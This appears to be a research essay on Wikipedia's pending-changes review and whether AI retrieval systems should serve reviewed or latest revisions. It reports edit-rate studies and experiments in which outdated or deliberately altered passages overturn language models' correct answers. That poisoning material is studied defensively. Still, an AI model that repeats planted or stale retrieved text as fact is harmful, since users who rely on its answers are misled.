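In January 2026, an officer of the US immigration agency ICE killed Renée Good in Minneapolis. *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?* reports that 207 accounts made 1,020 edits to Wikipedia's article on the killing in about 36 hours, or one edit every two minutes, and that editors renamed it twice. Later that month, Benton (2026), in *At 25, Wikipedia shows news doesn't need to look like news*, counted 2,204 edits by 331 people and nearly 1.4 million views, so almost half of the edits came in those first 36 hours.

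News events can also lead to many edits in a short time on long-established pages. Benton reports that the article on Nicolás Maduro received 647 edits in one week, after US strikes on Venezuela. That was about one in seven of its 4,493 edits since 2006.

When the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot and killed in September 2025, editors created an article on the shooting within moments, before anyone had declared him dead. They changed its title from "Shooting of" to "Killing of" to "Assassination of" as the facts and the press coverage developed. Meanwhile, people were adding abuse to Kirk's biography, suggesting that he had deserved it. The writer Stephen Harrison, quoted by White, says that volunteers removed these edits within minutes or seconds during the first 24 hours, but he doesn't say how many there were.

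On a busy page, even a delay of seconds or minutes can expose many readers to a bad edit. The main English article on the Japanese earthquake had over 533,700 views on its first day, or about 500 a minute from the time it appeared. At that rate, an insult that stands for two minutes reaches about 1,000 readers.

Kirk's widow first had her own article the day after his death. Fox News reported soon afterwards that it was locked while editors debated whether to delete it. Locking prevents poisoned text more thoroughly than review does, since a blocked edit never becomes a revision, but it also blocks outsiders' corrections. Statistics on review delays exclude those corrections because they never enter the queue.

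Sometimes editors can't agree on what the current text should be. In November 2026, newspapers reported that a guard at Arlington National Cemetery had scolded the US politician Pete Hegseth for laughing, and someone added the incident to Wikipedia's article on the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. Bri, Beta Beta Beta and colleagues (2026) report in *Wikipedian governor-elect of Alaska* that the article's views rose from just over 1,000 on 10 November to more than 130,000 two days later, while editors repeatedly removed and restored the passage. If each revert restarts an aged-revision rule's 24-hour wait, the system keeps serving the text from before the dispute for as long as the dispute lasts, even if other parts of the page have changed.

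The speed of removal also depends on software that can fail. In October 2026, a security flaw in PHP, the programming language behind Wikipedia, led the foundation to shut down several services for two days. The outage took the anti-vandalism program ClueBot NG offline, and edits fell by about half. Anyone estimating how long bad edits last should treat those days separately, though they could also provide a rare comparison of editing with and without the program.

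### How much event text would skip the queue

Under FlaggedRevs, a trusted editor's changes can appear immediately, so the review delay on a news page depends heavily on who writes it. A small group usually writes most of the text. In one breaking-news article examined by The Signpost (2015), ten people made 58% of the edits and added more than two thirds of the text, while over half of the contributors made only one edit.

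Larger samples show the same pattern. Of the 3,217 people who edited articles related to the Japanese earthquake, 2,685 edited only one of the 84 articles, while one person worked on 65. Keegan found, from about 3,000 articles on events, that a core group consistently edits such pages in the first 24 hours (Lichterman, 2014). Keegan and his co-authors also found that contributors to articles started during the news came back to revise one another's work more than contributors to articles on older accidents did. Experienced editors replace or complement the amateurs who get there first, Keegan wrote in a passage quoted by The Daily Dot.

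These studies don't establish that two thirds of the edits to a news article would skip the queue, because they counted edits on English Wikipedia. Prolific editors there would probably have trusted status on German Wikipedia, but that isn't certain. Averages can also mislead in a long collaboration. *A Quantitative Portrait of Wikipedia's High-Tempo Collaborations during the 2020 Coronavirus Pandemic* (Keegan and Tan, 2020) covered 973,940 revisions by 134,337 editors, or about seven each, but the core group made more than that and many people edited only once.

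The more serious obstacle is the rule that a trusted edit must wait if an earlier edit is still pending. At the Renée Good article's pace of 28 edits an hour, if trusted editors make 58% of the edits, one that needs review arrives every five minutes on average. If a reviewer clears the page ten minutes after the first pending edit, the page has a pending edit about 66% of the time, by the formula for batched reviews in the previous section. Even if trusted editors make 90% of the edits, the page has a pending edit 32% of the time.

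When reviewers are that attentive, however, the served text is only minutes behind, which matters little for most questions. The delay becomes serious when nobody with reviewing rights is watching, for instance at night or on a page that an event affects only slightly. After a flood, for example, the article on a small town it hit may be more of a problem than the article on the flood.

German Wikipedia's records could show how much text goes live without waiting for manual review, because the software labels automatic reviews. Someone would have to take the articles on a set of events, find the share of revisions that went live immediately, and measure how long the others waited. The medians for the whole edition cannot show this, because a few busy pages barely affect them.

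### A replay test

Delays and edit counts describe only the pages, but a replay test would measure what users lose. It would reconstruct the text each policy would have served at a past moment, then ask a model the same questions with each version.

The experimenters should choose events for the test without looking at how well review worked. They could use a list of front-page stories or an automatic rule such as the one in *MJ no more* (2013). That rule flags a group of related articles as possible breaking news if it has had at least five edits, from at least two people, no more than 60 seconds apart, with the last one in the past four minutes. Its designers set these thresholds after watching only a few hours of edits, and the rule favours events that attract many editors. The sample should therefore also include pages such as the flooded town's, as well as ordinary pages on quiet days.

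For each page, the experimenters list all revisions with the times they were saved and reviewed. They then work out which revision each policy would have served at regular moments, say every 15 minutes for three days. They use only information available at each moment, so a revert at 16:00 must not influence the choice at 15:00. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, has a command that lists pages with pending edits, but it shows the current queue, so a study of past events needs the review log instead. The experimenters also need to track pages by their permanent number, because titles change. Benton's list of the week's busiest articles includes the Renée Good article and the article on the Venezuelan strikes twice each, under old and new names.

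Templates, which are separate pages whose text appears inside other pages, can make the test underestimate staleness. After the Japanese earthquake, an editor put the death toll in a template so that one change would update every article, and 57 people revised the template 208 times. Those revisions do not appear in the articles' own histories. If the software displays an old revision of an article with today's template, the old text appears with the new number. The experimenters therefore have to restore each template to the same moment as the article.

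The questions should include some whose answers changed during the event, with the time of each change taken from news reports, and some whose answers stayed the same. The model answers each question several times from each version of the page, because its answers vary, and gets the same instructions every time. The events should be later than the model's training data, or it may answer correctly from memory when the page is out of date. People have to judge whether each edit was vandalism, an honest mistake or a real update. This is laborious but feasible. *Editorial governance under pressure* (2026), a study of US politicians' pages during the 2024 election, involved annotating more than 1,700 edits by hand.

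Each question at each moment then falls into one of four groups. With invented numbers for 1,000 cases, the result might look like this:

| | Reviewed revision gives a correct answer | Reviewed revision gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revision gives a correct answer | 900 | 60 |
| Latest revision gives a wrong answer | 10 | 30 |

Both versions fail in the 30 cases at the bottom right, often because nobody had added the news yet. The policies differ only in the 60 cases where review withheld a needed update and the 10 where it kept out something bad. If poisoned text caused all 10, the break-even ratio is 6.

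Counting every case equally would repeat the mistake of averaging over time, so cases need to be weighted by how often people ask about them. AI companies keep their query logs private, but Wikimedia publishes hourly page views, which are a reasonable stand-in. The margin of error should be based on the number of events rather than questions, because one slow reviewer can leave hundreds of answers about the same event out of date.

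German Wikipedia is the natural place to run the test, and Russian Wikipedia would show what happens when reviewers can't keep up with the queue. On English Wikipedia, the test could compare the latest revision with an older one for almost any article, but with a reviewed one only for the few thousand pages that have one.

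## Before-and-after studies of reviewing edits before publication

Wikipedia editions began turning on FlaggedRevs one after another in 2008, which is the closest thing to an experiment on reviewing edits before publication. Comparing each edition before and after the change gives some idea of how much bad text review keeps from readers and whether it drives contributors away.

### Seventeen editions

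Tran and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for 17 editions, from German and Russian to Esperanto and Interlingua. They started with the 24 editions that had adopted the system and dropped those with very few edits or without records of when and how each edit became public.

The study counted monthly edits to articles in each edition for a year before the switch and a year after. Its method, interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before a change and another to the months after. An immediate effect appears as a jump between the lines, and a gradual one as a change in slope. The model includes a separate underlying trend for each edition, so one wiki's steady growth isn't mistaken for an effect of review.

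The study had no control group, so a new anti-vandalism program that started in the same month as review could also have produced a jump. But the editions adopted review at different times, so such a coincidence would have had to happen repeatedly to explain the average.

The main outcome was the number of reverted edits that readers could have seen. Before the switch, every edit that someone later reverted counted. Afterwards, an untrusted editor's edit counted only if a reviewer had approved it before the revert. The table gives the jump at the switch for this and two other outcomes, in standard deviations.

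| Who made the edits | Visible edits later reverted | All edits | Share of edits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out editors | −1.78 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| Registered editors, first edit | −1.76 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Returning registered editors | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.32 | −0.33 |

Only four of these twelve figures are clearly distinguishable from chance: the three large falls in the first column and the fall in edits by logged-out people. The researchers lowered their threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.00625 because they ran several tests. In their text, they treat the fall in logged-out edits as missing the stricter threshold, but their table gives a p-value of 0.003, which is below it.

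The drop in visible bad edits partly follows from the definition, since a system that hides edits until approval also hides the ones that reviewers reject. But the drop also depended on reviewers rejecting bad edits, because the count would not have changed if they had approved everything and left others to revert the bad edits later.

Returning registered editors show no significant change, which fits the way the system works, because many of them had trusted status and their edits still went live at once. (The study couldn't separate the trusted ones from the rest.)

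### What 1.78 standard deviations means

The standard deviation here measures how much an edition's monthly count varied. Dividing by it gives the tiny Interlingua edition the same weight as the German one, but also makes the results easy to misread.

A fall of 1.78 standard deviations indicates a sharp and consistent change across the editions, but it doesn't give the percentage of bad edits that review stopped. The standard deviation in this study appears to cover the whole two years. If so, a count that dropped from one steady level to another exactly halfway through would fall by two standard deviations, whether it went from 100 to 90 or from 100 to 5.

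The count also gives an insult that stood for ten seconds the same weight as a false date that stood for a year. It leaves out bad edits that nobody reverted, which are probably the subtle kind that accounted for most of the exposure in the earlier model.

It would therefore be a mistake to use 1.78 to calculate how much safer reviewed text is for an AI system. The result is still good evidence that review stops a lot of the vandalism that editors recognise.

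### Did review drive people away?

Critics of review expected Wikipedia to lose contributors, because people like to see their edits appear immediately. Supporters hoped it would discourage vandals for the same reason.

Logged-out people made fewer edits after the switch, but the share that others reverted barely changed. Review seems to have discouraged helpful and unhelpful contributors in about the same proportion. Some of the lost edits would have been updates, but the freshness cost doesn't include updates that were never written.

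To study newcomers, the researchers followed nearly two million account names and internet addresses that first edited within 90 days of the switch, and checked whether each came back within 60 days. Among registered newcomers whose first edits never became public, the predicted return rate was 67% before the switch. The study reports a 2% reduction afterwards, and its coefficients imply a fall of about one percentage point.

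The researchers' simulations showed that their method would detect a jump of 0.4 standard deviations at least 80% of the time. The estimated fall in everyone's edits was 0.32, so they could easily have missed a real decline of that size. Their conclusion that the harms were moderate at most is fair, but it doesn't rule out a loss that a small community would notice. It also covers only the first year, before some editions had built up their worst backlogs.

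Hungarian Wikipedia later tried the opposite change. From 9 April 2018 it showed all readers the latest revision and used FlaggedRevs only to organise checking, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyze effect of huwiki FlaggedRevs configuration change on problematic edits*. Its administrators hoped to keep more new editors. Tran and colleagues' 2024 case study, which dates the trial to 2017, reports that the administrators saw no noticeable effect. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Revert FlaggedRevs changes on the Hungarian Wikipedia*, the community was still divided about what the change had done when it voted to restore the reviewed default. The old setting returned in December 2020.

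One wiki's trial is weak evidence by itself, but its result matches the larger study's. Hiding unreviewed edits doesn't appear to make much difference to whether newcomers stay.

### What a "reviewed" mark certifies

An AI system reads the text that reviewers accept, so the standard for accepting edits matters as well as which edits are rejected. The written standard is low. One German editor quoted in the 2024 case study could find only the requirement that an article contain no obvious, wilful vandalism, and complained that it was unclear whether this covered deliberate falsification. A moderator on Polish Wikipedia said reviewers there were still arguing over the standard, with some demanding higher quality than the tool requires. The same review mark can therefore mean different things on different pages of one edition.

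English Wikipedia's guideline on reviewing pending changes requires reviewers to have a reasonable editing history, be familiar with the basic content policies and be able to recognise vandalism.

Wikipedia's essay on pending changes argues for keeping the standard low because reviewers who judged whether claims were true would get drawn into a content dispute on every article they touched. Checking can also be impractical, since someone may have to find a printed source. An English editor quoted in the case study asked what a reviewer should do if someone adds a damaging claim about a person's daughter and cites a printed magazine.

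The essay also advises reviewers to accept an edit with a less serious fault and then correct it, though a 2016 notice warns that this passage may be out of date. The reviewed version then briefly contains a fault that the reviewer knows about.

A review date can also mislead, because reviewers check only what has changed. A sentence unchanged since 2009 can appear in a revision reviewed yesterday. Developers who want to know how old a fact is need to find the edit that introduced it, and even that edit shows only when someone wrote the fact down.

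### Errors that survive

The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*'s 2025 check of German Wikipedia gives an idea of how many such sentences there are. Its reporters used AI to look for anomalies in a random sample of articles, and the paper's archivists then examined the results. According to heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information*, an article was listed as faulty only if two people were convinced that something in it was wrong.

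At least 20% of the articles contained outdated information, and almost as many contained information that had never been correct. Adding the two gives the 40% that *How reliable are German Wikipedia articles?* (Nieberg, 2026) attributes to the newspaper. Some articles presumably had both faults, so the newspaper's own figure of more than a third is safer.

The outdated statements included a 2009 count of Levi's shops and a figure of 160 million speakers for Indonesian, which has long had more than 200 million. One of the false statements named the wrong production company in the article on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

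Nearly all of these errors must have been in reviewed text, because so few German articles have edits pending, though the newspaper was not testing the review system. The old shop count was probably right when someone first approved it, and the reviewed mark doesn't expire. The statements that were never correct are stronger evidence that review doesn't verify facts, but some may be older than FlaggedRevs, and others may come from trusted editors, whose work nobody else had to review.

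The check itself had errors. Smallbones and Kolbe describe how the paper wrongly faulted an article about the route of a Scottish road, and how a supposed mistake in a politician's birth year turned out to reflect conflicting dates that she herself had given. The AI search must also have missed some faults, which no archivist then saw. The true share of faulty articles could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

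More thorough review doesn't remove every error either. Other editors examine English Wikipedia's featured articles in detail before the articles earn that status. In a test described by The Signpost (2025), ChatGPT had to find at least one error in each of a series of featured articles. It found some real errors but also reported mistakes that weren't there.

Warning labels are of limited help in finding outdated pages. German Wikipedia had an "out of date" notice on about 8,000 pages, while the newspaper's sample implied that more than 600,000 needed one. An AI system that treated only the labelled pages as outdated would identify little more than 1% of the pages that needed a notice.

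### Why review stopped spreading

If review hid so much vandalism with so little measurable harm, one might expect more editions to have adopted it. In a 2024 case study, Tran and colleagues examined why more had not. They analysed 67 documents, many of them very long community discussions, and interviewed seven administrators, moderators and Wikimedia Foundation staff.

Many editors disliked the idea of review. On German Wikipedia, opponents objected that it created a hierarchy on a site where almost everyone had held the same powers. An administrator of Persian Wikipedia said it took away the instant gratification that kept volunteers going. Editors of English Wikipedia decided in 2009 that they didn't have enough people to review the whole encyclopedia. They already had semi-protection, which blocks edits by new and unregistered users on troubled pages, so they judged review against a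 tool they knew.

The foundation formally stopped new installations in 2017 but had rejected requests before then. MediaWiki's *Extension:FlaggedRevs* dates the last new installation on a Wikimedia site to 2014. When Kazakh Wikipedia asked for the system in 2015, its request was refused, apparently by foundation staff. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable FlaggedRevs extension on kk.wikipedia* gives the reasons: the system made it harder to engage new users, complicated an already confusing interface, and badly affected the quantity, quality and depth of the wikis that used it.

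Little data supported the claims about quantity and quality. A member of the foundation's moderation tools team told the researchers that he had looked for the numbers and found only a "feeling it's bad". The 17-edition study, published five years after the halt, contradicts the strongest of these claims, at least for the first year of use.

The practical objections were better founded. Outside contractors and developers at Wikimedia Deutschland, the German chapter, built the software, and volunteers took over its upkeep after the contractors moved on. By the time of the interviews, one person was maintaining the code. According to another ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, each new installation needed someone who had no conscientious objection to the system and could spend two to six hours on the initial set-up, plus more time over the following weeks or months. MediaWiki's documentation now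 warns against using the software on live sites.

Even communities that already had the review system found it hard to change. Indonesian Wikipedia voted in 2017 to limit review to selected pages, as English Wikipedia does, but the developers didn't act until 2021, partly because they had misunderstood the request. Some smaller editions kept the system but asked for a setting that shows readers the latest revision by default, because they couldn't review edits quickly enough. An AI developer who assumes the default page is always reviewed would get unreviewed text from those editions.

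### Asking volunteers for more

Developers who want more text reviewed sooner therefore want something that several communities have deliberately reduced. The workforce is also shrinking. German Wikipedia has about half as many volunteers as in 2008 and four times as many articles, or about eight times as many per volunteer.

Pressure to review faster could also lower the quality of reviews. An editor quoted in the case study distinguished people who examine every change to the pages they know from people who skim changes to hundreds or thousands of pages for vandalism. Skimming clears a queue much faster. If it replaced close examination, review delays would fall, but reviewers would miss more of the subtle errors in the edits they approve.

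Paying editors might help. The organisation researcher Leonhard Dobusch suggested a budget of €5 million a year to pay about 50 editors to keep German articles current. An AI company could afford that, but a representative of Wikimedia Deutschland said that paying people to maintain articles was not realistic and that nobody was considering it.

The best argument for trying to extend review anyway is that the measured harm to participation is small. This answers the objection that review damages a wiki, but extending it would still require reviewers and software repairs. The results also come from 17 editions that adopted the system when it was new and its supporters were enthusiastic. A community that had already rejected review, and now faced it for the convenience of AI companies, might lose more of its editors than those editions did.

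## Experiments on what outdated text does to AI answers

After reading an outdated page, an AI system may state the old fact, say that it doesn't know, or answer correctly because it found the current fact in another source. The earlier model assumed that the system always repeats the old fact, but the freshness cost depends on how often each outcome occurs. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving AI systems outdated text.

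### Overturning a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which official advice or rules had changed. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. One legal example is a doctrine under which US courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades, until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024.

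The researchers asked a model each question without any document and kept the questions it answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with one outdated document in the prompt and counted how many the model no longer answered correctly. Each document was a single sentence giving a year and the old recommendation, and it was accurate when that recommendation applied.

The main results come from medical questions put to two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. (The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

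| What the prompt contained | Correct answers lost, Llama-8B | Correct answers lost, Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The dated sentence | 30% | 37% |
| The same, described as "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| The dated sentence, with an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |

The instruction was to prefer the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Developers often give RAG systems similar instructions to stop models from answering from memory, so the bottom row may be closer to real products than the top one. The middle row suggests that presenting a reviewed revision as "the current version" is risky, although the label had no clear effect on Llama.

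The results varied by field. With only the dated sentence, Llama lost 15% to 17% of its correct answers in law, software and platform policy, while Qwen lost 29% to 44%. With the instruction added, four models of up to 72 billion parameters lost 17% to 91%, and the larger models were not consistently more resistant.

GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from OpenAI, correctly answered at least 92% of the questions in each field without help. One outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It overturned 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, but these samples are too small to give reliable rates.

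When six models received the up-to-date sentence for each medical question, they corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong answers and kept all their correct ones. Models therefore readily follow retrieved text whether or not it still applies, which makes outdated revisions harmful but also makes fresh ones worth having.

### The same text on two dates

A model that could recognise expired text would be much safer to use with old revisions. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals for which official sources gave the date when the old advice stopped applying. The experiment had four steps:

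1. The model received the old text, a question, a date standing for "today", and two possible answers, one old and one current.
2. In one run, "today" fell before the advice expired, so the old answer was right. In the other, it fell afterwards, so the current answer was right. Nothing else in the prompt changed.
3. The researchers repeated both runs with an explicit statement of when the advice stopped applying, first as a sentence and then as a small table.
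4. They took the share of old answers in the "before" runs and subtracted the share in the "after" runs. A model that always switched would score 100 points, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

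With dates alone, Qwen-72B made the required switch on 6 of the 50 items. With an explicit end date, it switched on all 50.

Dates alone gave a poor result partly because they don't provide enough information. When a model reads a 2015 guideline in 2023, the two dates don't establish that the guideline has lapsed, because many guidelines last longer than eight years. The model must already have information about the change.

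The good result is also less useful for a wiki than it looks, because the model had two answers to choose from. Once it rejected the old one, it could pick the other without knowing anything about the current advice. Someone who asks who runs the ferry company doesn't give the model two names to choose from. From an end date, the model could learn that Anna Lindt no longer runs it, but not that Jonas Pohl does.

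In any case, nobody has an end date to give the model while an edit is pending. The software knows when the edit arrived, but not whether it is correct or whether it changed the fact that the user is asking about. (Some policies label text as unreviewed, which is a weaker signal.)

The two small models also often followed outdated medical sentences that they had judged superseded or uncertain. When asked to judge each sentence, Llama-8B marked all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen-7B marked 76 of the outdated ones as uncertain. When told to follow the document, Llama still lost 35 of 53 correct answers, and Qwen lost 36 of the 49 for which it had marked the sentence uncertain. Nearly all the answers that replaced them stated the old recommendation outright.

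### Choosing newer documents first

Another defence is to select better text before the model sees it. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents per question. Ordinary search returned the document closest in meaning to the question. Their re-ranking rule took the four closest documents and scored them with equal weight on closeness and recency, plus a small bonus for wording that indicated a replacement.

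When the dates were accurate, re-ranking lowered the failure rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. The rate fell most for Qwen in law, from 64% to 54%, so most of its answers there still failed. Without dates, the effect ranged from a four-point drop in the failure rate to a rise of about one point. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranking rule never selected the current document.

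A reviewed-only system can't use this method to recover a pending update, because the newer revision is not in the collection. Ranking wiki pages by date is also risky, because it would treat every old sentence in a recently reviewed page as new.

### Wikipedia pages a few weeks out of date

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, used text much closer to what a review delay produces. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, used software to find sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model write questions, each with an old and a new answer. This gave 96,124 questions, including who is Master of the Horse, a post that passed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde between the June and July copies.

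The team tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. The prompts with retrieved passages gave the current date and the date each passage last changed. All prompts told the model to reply "Unsure" if it was not sure. In the table, each set of three figures gives the percentages of correct, unsure and wrong answers. The prompts for every row except the first also included two irrelevant passages.

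| Passages supplied | Llama-70B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 / 62 / 29 | 4 / 81 / 15 | 1 / 97 / 2 |
| Outdated only | 14 / 5 / 81 | 12 / 10 / 77 | 8 / 23 / 69 |
| Outdated and current | 81 / 5 / 15 | 69 / 12 / 19 | 54 / 26 / 20 |
| Current only | 93 / 3 / 4 | 89 / 6 / 5 | 77 / 19 / 4 |

For a fact that has changed, an outdated page was much worse than no page. It raised Llama-70B's wrong answers from 29% to 81%, mainly by replacing "don't know" responses. These errors are understandable, because a passage edited a few weeks ago looks reliable and contains no sign that someone new holds the post.

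Adding the current passage recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the three models still did clearly worse than with the current passage alone. The order of the passages also mattered. With no irrelevant passages, Llama-70B was right 90% of the time when the newer passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen-7B was right 42% of the time when the newer passage came first and 70% when it came last. A developer who supplies both an old and a new revision therefore has to test the order on the model in use.

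Ouyang and colleagues also found that filtering by date removes current text along with outdated text. Their search engine's first five results included an outdated version for 88% of questions and a current version for 87%. Favouring newer documents cut the outdated share to 50%, but it also cut the current share to 70%.

### Hours instead of years

The guidance in *Stale-Document Poisoning* was often years old, while most review delays last hours or days. The 30% and 37% figures don't apply to these short delays, because they count only answers that the model already had right. A model can have learned about a 2019 change in medical advice during training, but not that a chief executive resigned at 13:10 today. In the second case, the model has no correct answer for the old revision to overturn.

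Memory is unreliable even for changes that are months old. Twelve models in the same study answered between 61% and 90% of questions on recent medical reversals correctly, compared with 88% to 100% for long-settled ones. (The two sets contained different questions, which may explain part of the gap.)

The HoH figures are the better guide because all the changes came after the December 2023 training cutoff that Meta reports for the Llama models. They suggest that when a fact has changed and the old page is the only source, most answers will be wrong. How recently the fact changed should make little difference. If anything, a revision saved this morning is harder for a model to recognize as outdated than a sentence dated 2015.

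Both benchmarks included only questions whose answers had changed, so these rates apply only to such questions, and 81% is not the error rate of a system that reads reviewed pages. The length of the delay determines how many questions are affected, and the earlier model estimated that number separately.

Real pages also differ from the test material. An article may mention that Lindt planned to leave in the spring, which could lead a careful model to treat the text as possibly outdated. It may also name her in three places, and an editor may update only one. Even the latest revision would then contain conflicting text.

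### When the page doesn't mention the event

Suppose a user asks why Lindt resigned. The old revision contains no reason for the resignation, and models handle missing information better than a plausible wrong answer.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared the two situations using the same questions. One version removed the passages that contained the answer, while the other changed the answer in a genuine passage, for example by replacing one singer's name with another. The altered text was false rather than outdated, but a model with no other information can't tell the difference.

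He tested three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and told them to decline if the text was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the information was missing, but 13.6% to 74.3% when a passage supported a wrong answer. Of the answers based on misleading passages, 63% repeated the false name and 3% were correct. The misleading passages contained enough text to answer the questions, so the instruction gave the models no reason to decline.

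Other tests show that AI agents don't always decline to answer when the information they need is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages from a document collection and let AI agents search what remained. A conventional agent declined to answer 77% of the time and gave a wrong answer 13% of the time. An agent that searched with explicit logical conditions declined 83% of the time and was wrong 8% of the time, probably because an empty search result is clearer evidence of missing information than loosely related text is.

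Models did much worse on medical multiple-choice questions. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", which even the better models chose in fewer than 40% of cases. A list of plausible options may push a model towards picking one, so the problem is probably less severe for ordinary questions.

A model can also give a wrong answer because a page doesn't mention a recent event. For example, a model that reads a page still naming Lindt as chief executive may tell the user that she hasn't resigned. None of these experiments measured how often a model rejects a true statement because its source is out of date.

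Admitting uncertainty is better for the user than giving a wrong answer, but worse than giving a correct one. HoH scored a correct answer as 1, an unsure one as 0 and a wrong one as −1, so an unsure answer falls half as far below a correct one as a wrong answer does. For someone who needs a refund today, an unsure answer may be less than half as bad as a wrong one, because they know to look elsewhere.

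### When another source has the news

AI assistants with web search can also read other websites, which may supply what the reviewed revision lacks. Testing this requires questions that a model can't answer from memory, and the questions in older tests no longer qualify.

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that included fast-changing facts and false premises. The paper showed that adding Google results to the prompt greatly improved answers, and that the number and order of the results affected their quality. But the questions stay the same while newer models train on newer text. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, found that seven models could now answer 55% to 74% of FreshQA correctly without internet access.

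Their replacement draws new questions from recent news. The first release tested 13 models on 200 checked questions about events in November and December 2025. Each model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. The results for six of them were:

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 82% |
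| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 27% |

Some of the spread comes from models using the search tools poorly. Kimi, for instance, called them in the wrong format in 44% of cases. The search software also mattered. GPT-5.2 reached 90% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude fell to 40% with Anthropic's.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average.

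Only 1.8% of the errors came from outdated information or confused dates. In over 70%, the system found nothing useful or found a source with different details. Outdated text had few chances to cause errors because most of the questions asked for details of a new report, such as a figure or a place, for which no older answer existed. LiveNewsBench also excluded questions whose answers might change. Both tests therefore measure the effect of missing events more than the effect of reversed facts.

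Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested 225 facts that had changed after mid-February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using live search, answered 93.5% of plain questions correctly, not counting those it declined. In one of its errors, when asked in August whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

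Luna answered from search snippets alone in 53.6% of cases. The researchers then gave identical search results, which always included a page with the true answer, to Luna and six open-model set-ups: GLM-5.3-Flash, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, gemma-4-31b (with and without reasoning) and qwen3-8b. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened.

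The questions for which models read pages may differ from those for which they don't, so that comparison doesn't prove that reading helps. In a second, more convincing test, Gemma accepted an outdated claim about an athlete's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page among the search results, and in none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. For qwen3-8b, the number fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

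A model that reads only snippets gets no immediate benefit from a switch to the latest revision, because snippets lag behind the page. Some systems don't search for the relevant fact at all. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro put the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in a holiday itinerary although it was closed until October 2027. When asked directly whether the museum would be open, the same model found that it was closed.

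The researchers tested eight leading models on recent deaths and departures from office. At high effort, almost every set-up answered at least 96.5% of direct questions about deaths correctly. Using their own search tools, the models did worse by a median of 27.5 points on requests that didn't mention the person, such as one for veteran computer scientists who could write a foreword. At low effort, the median gap was 40.5 points. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only requests for which the model had always recommended the person with search switched off.

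In most of those failures, the models answered from memory without looking up whether the person was still alive. A fresher revision can't help if the model never fetches the page, so these errors aren't part of the freshness cost.

These results change the break-even ratio in the earlier event-day example. The reviewed-only policy gave outdated text for 60% of questions and prevented poisoned answers to 1%, so the ratio was 60. If the page is the model's only source and 81% of the affected answers are wrong, as for Llama-70B in HoH, the ratio falls to about 49. If the model also has a current source and 15% of those answers are wrong, it falls to 9. But other sources can also contradict poisoned text. If they halved the number of poisoned answers under both policies, review would prevent half as many, and the ratio would rise to 18.

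## Policies that mix reviewed and unreviewed text

Models rarely recognise an outdated page, so a hybrid policy has to do most of its filtering before the text reaches the model. Software must select which unreviewed text to admit, using the information available soon after an edit is saved. For Wikipedia, much of this information comes from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service for organisations that use its content in bulk.

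### What the data feed contains

Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* describes three ways to get articles. Snapshot provides a file of a whole project, On-demand looks up one page, and Realtime sends the latest revision of a page every time someone changes it. The records include several signals that a hybrid policy could use:

| Signal | What it gives | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
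| Reviewed status | Whether the revision has been marked as stable under FlaggedRevs | Covers only pages that use review |
| Breaking news | Whether the article seems to be about a current news event | True or false, with no degree of confidence |
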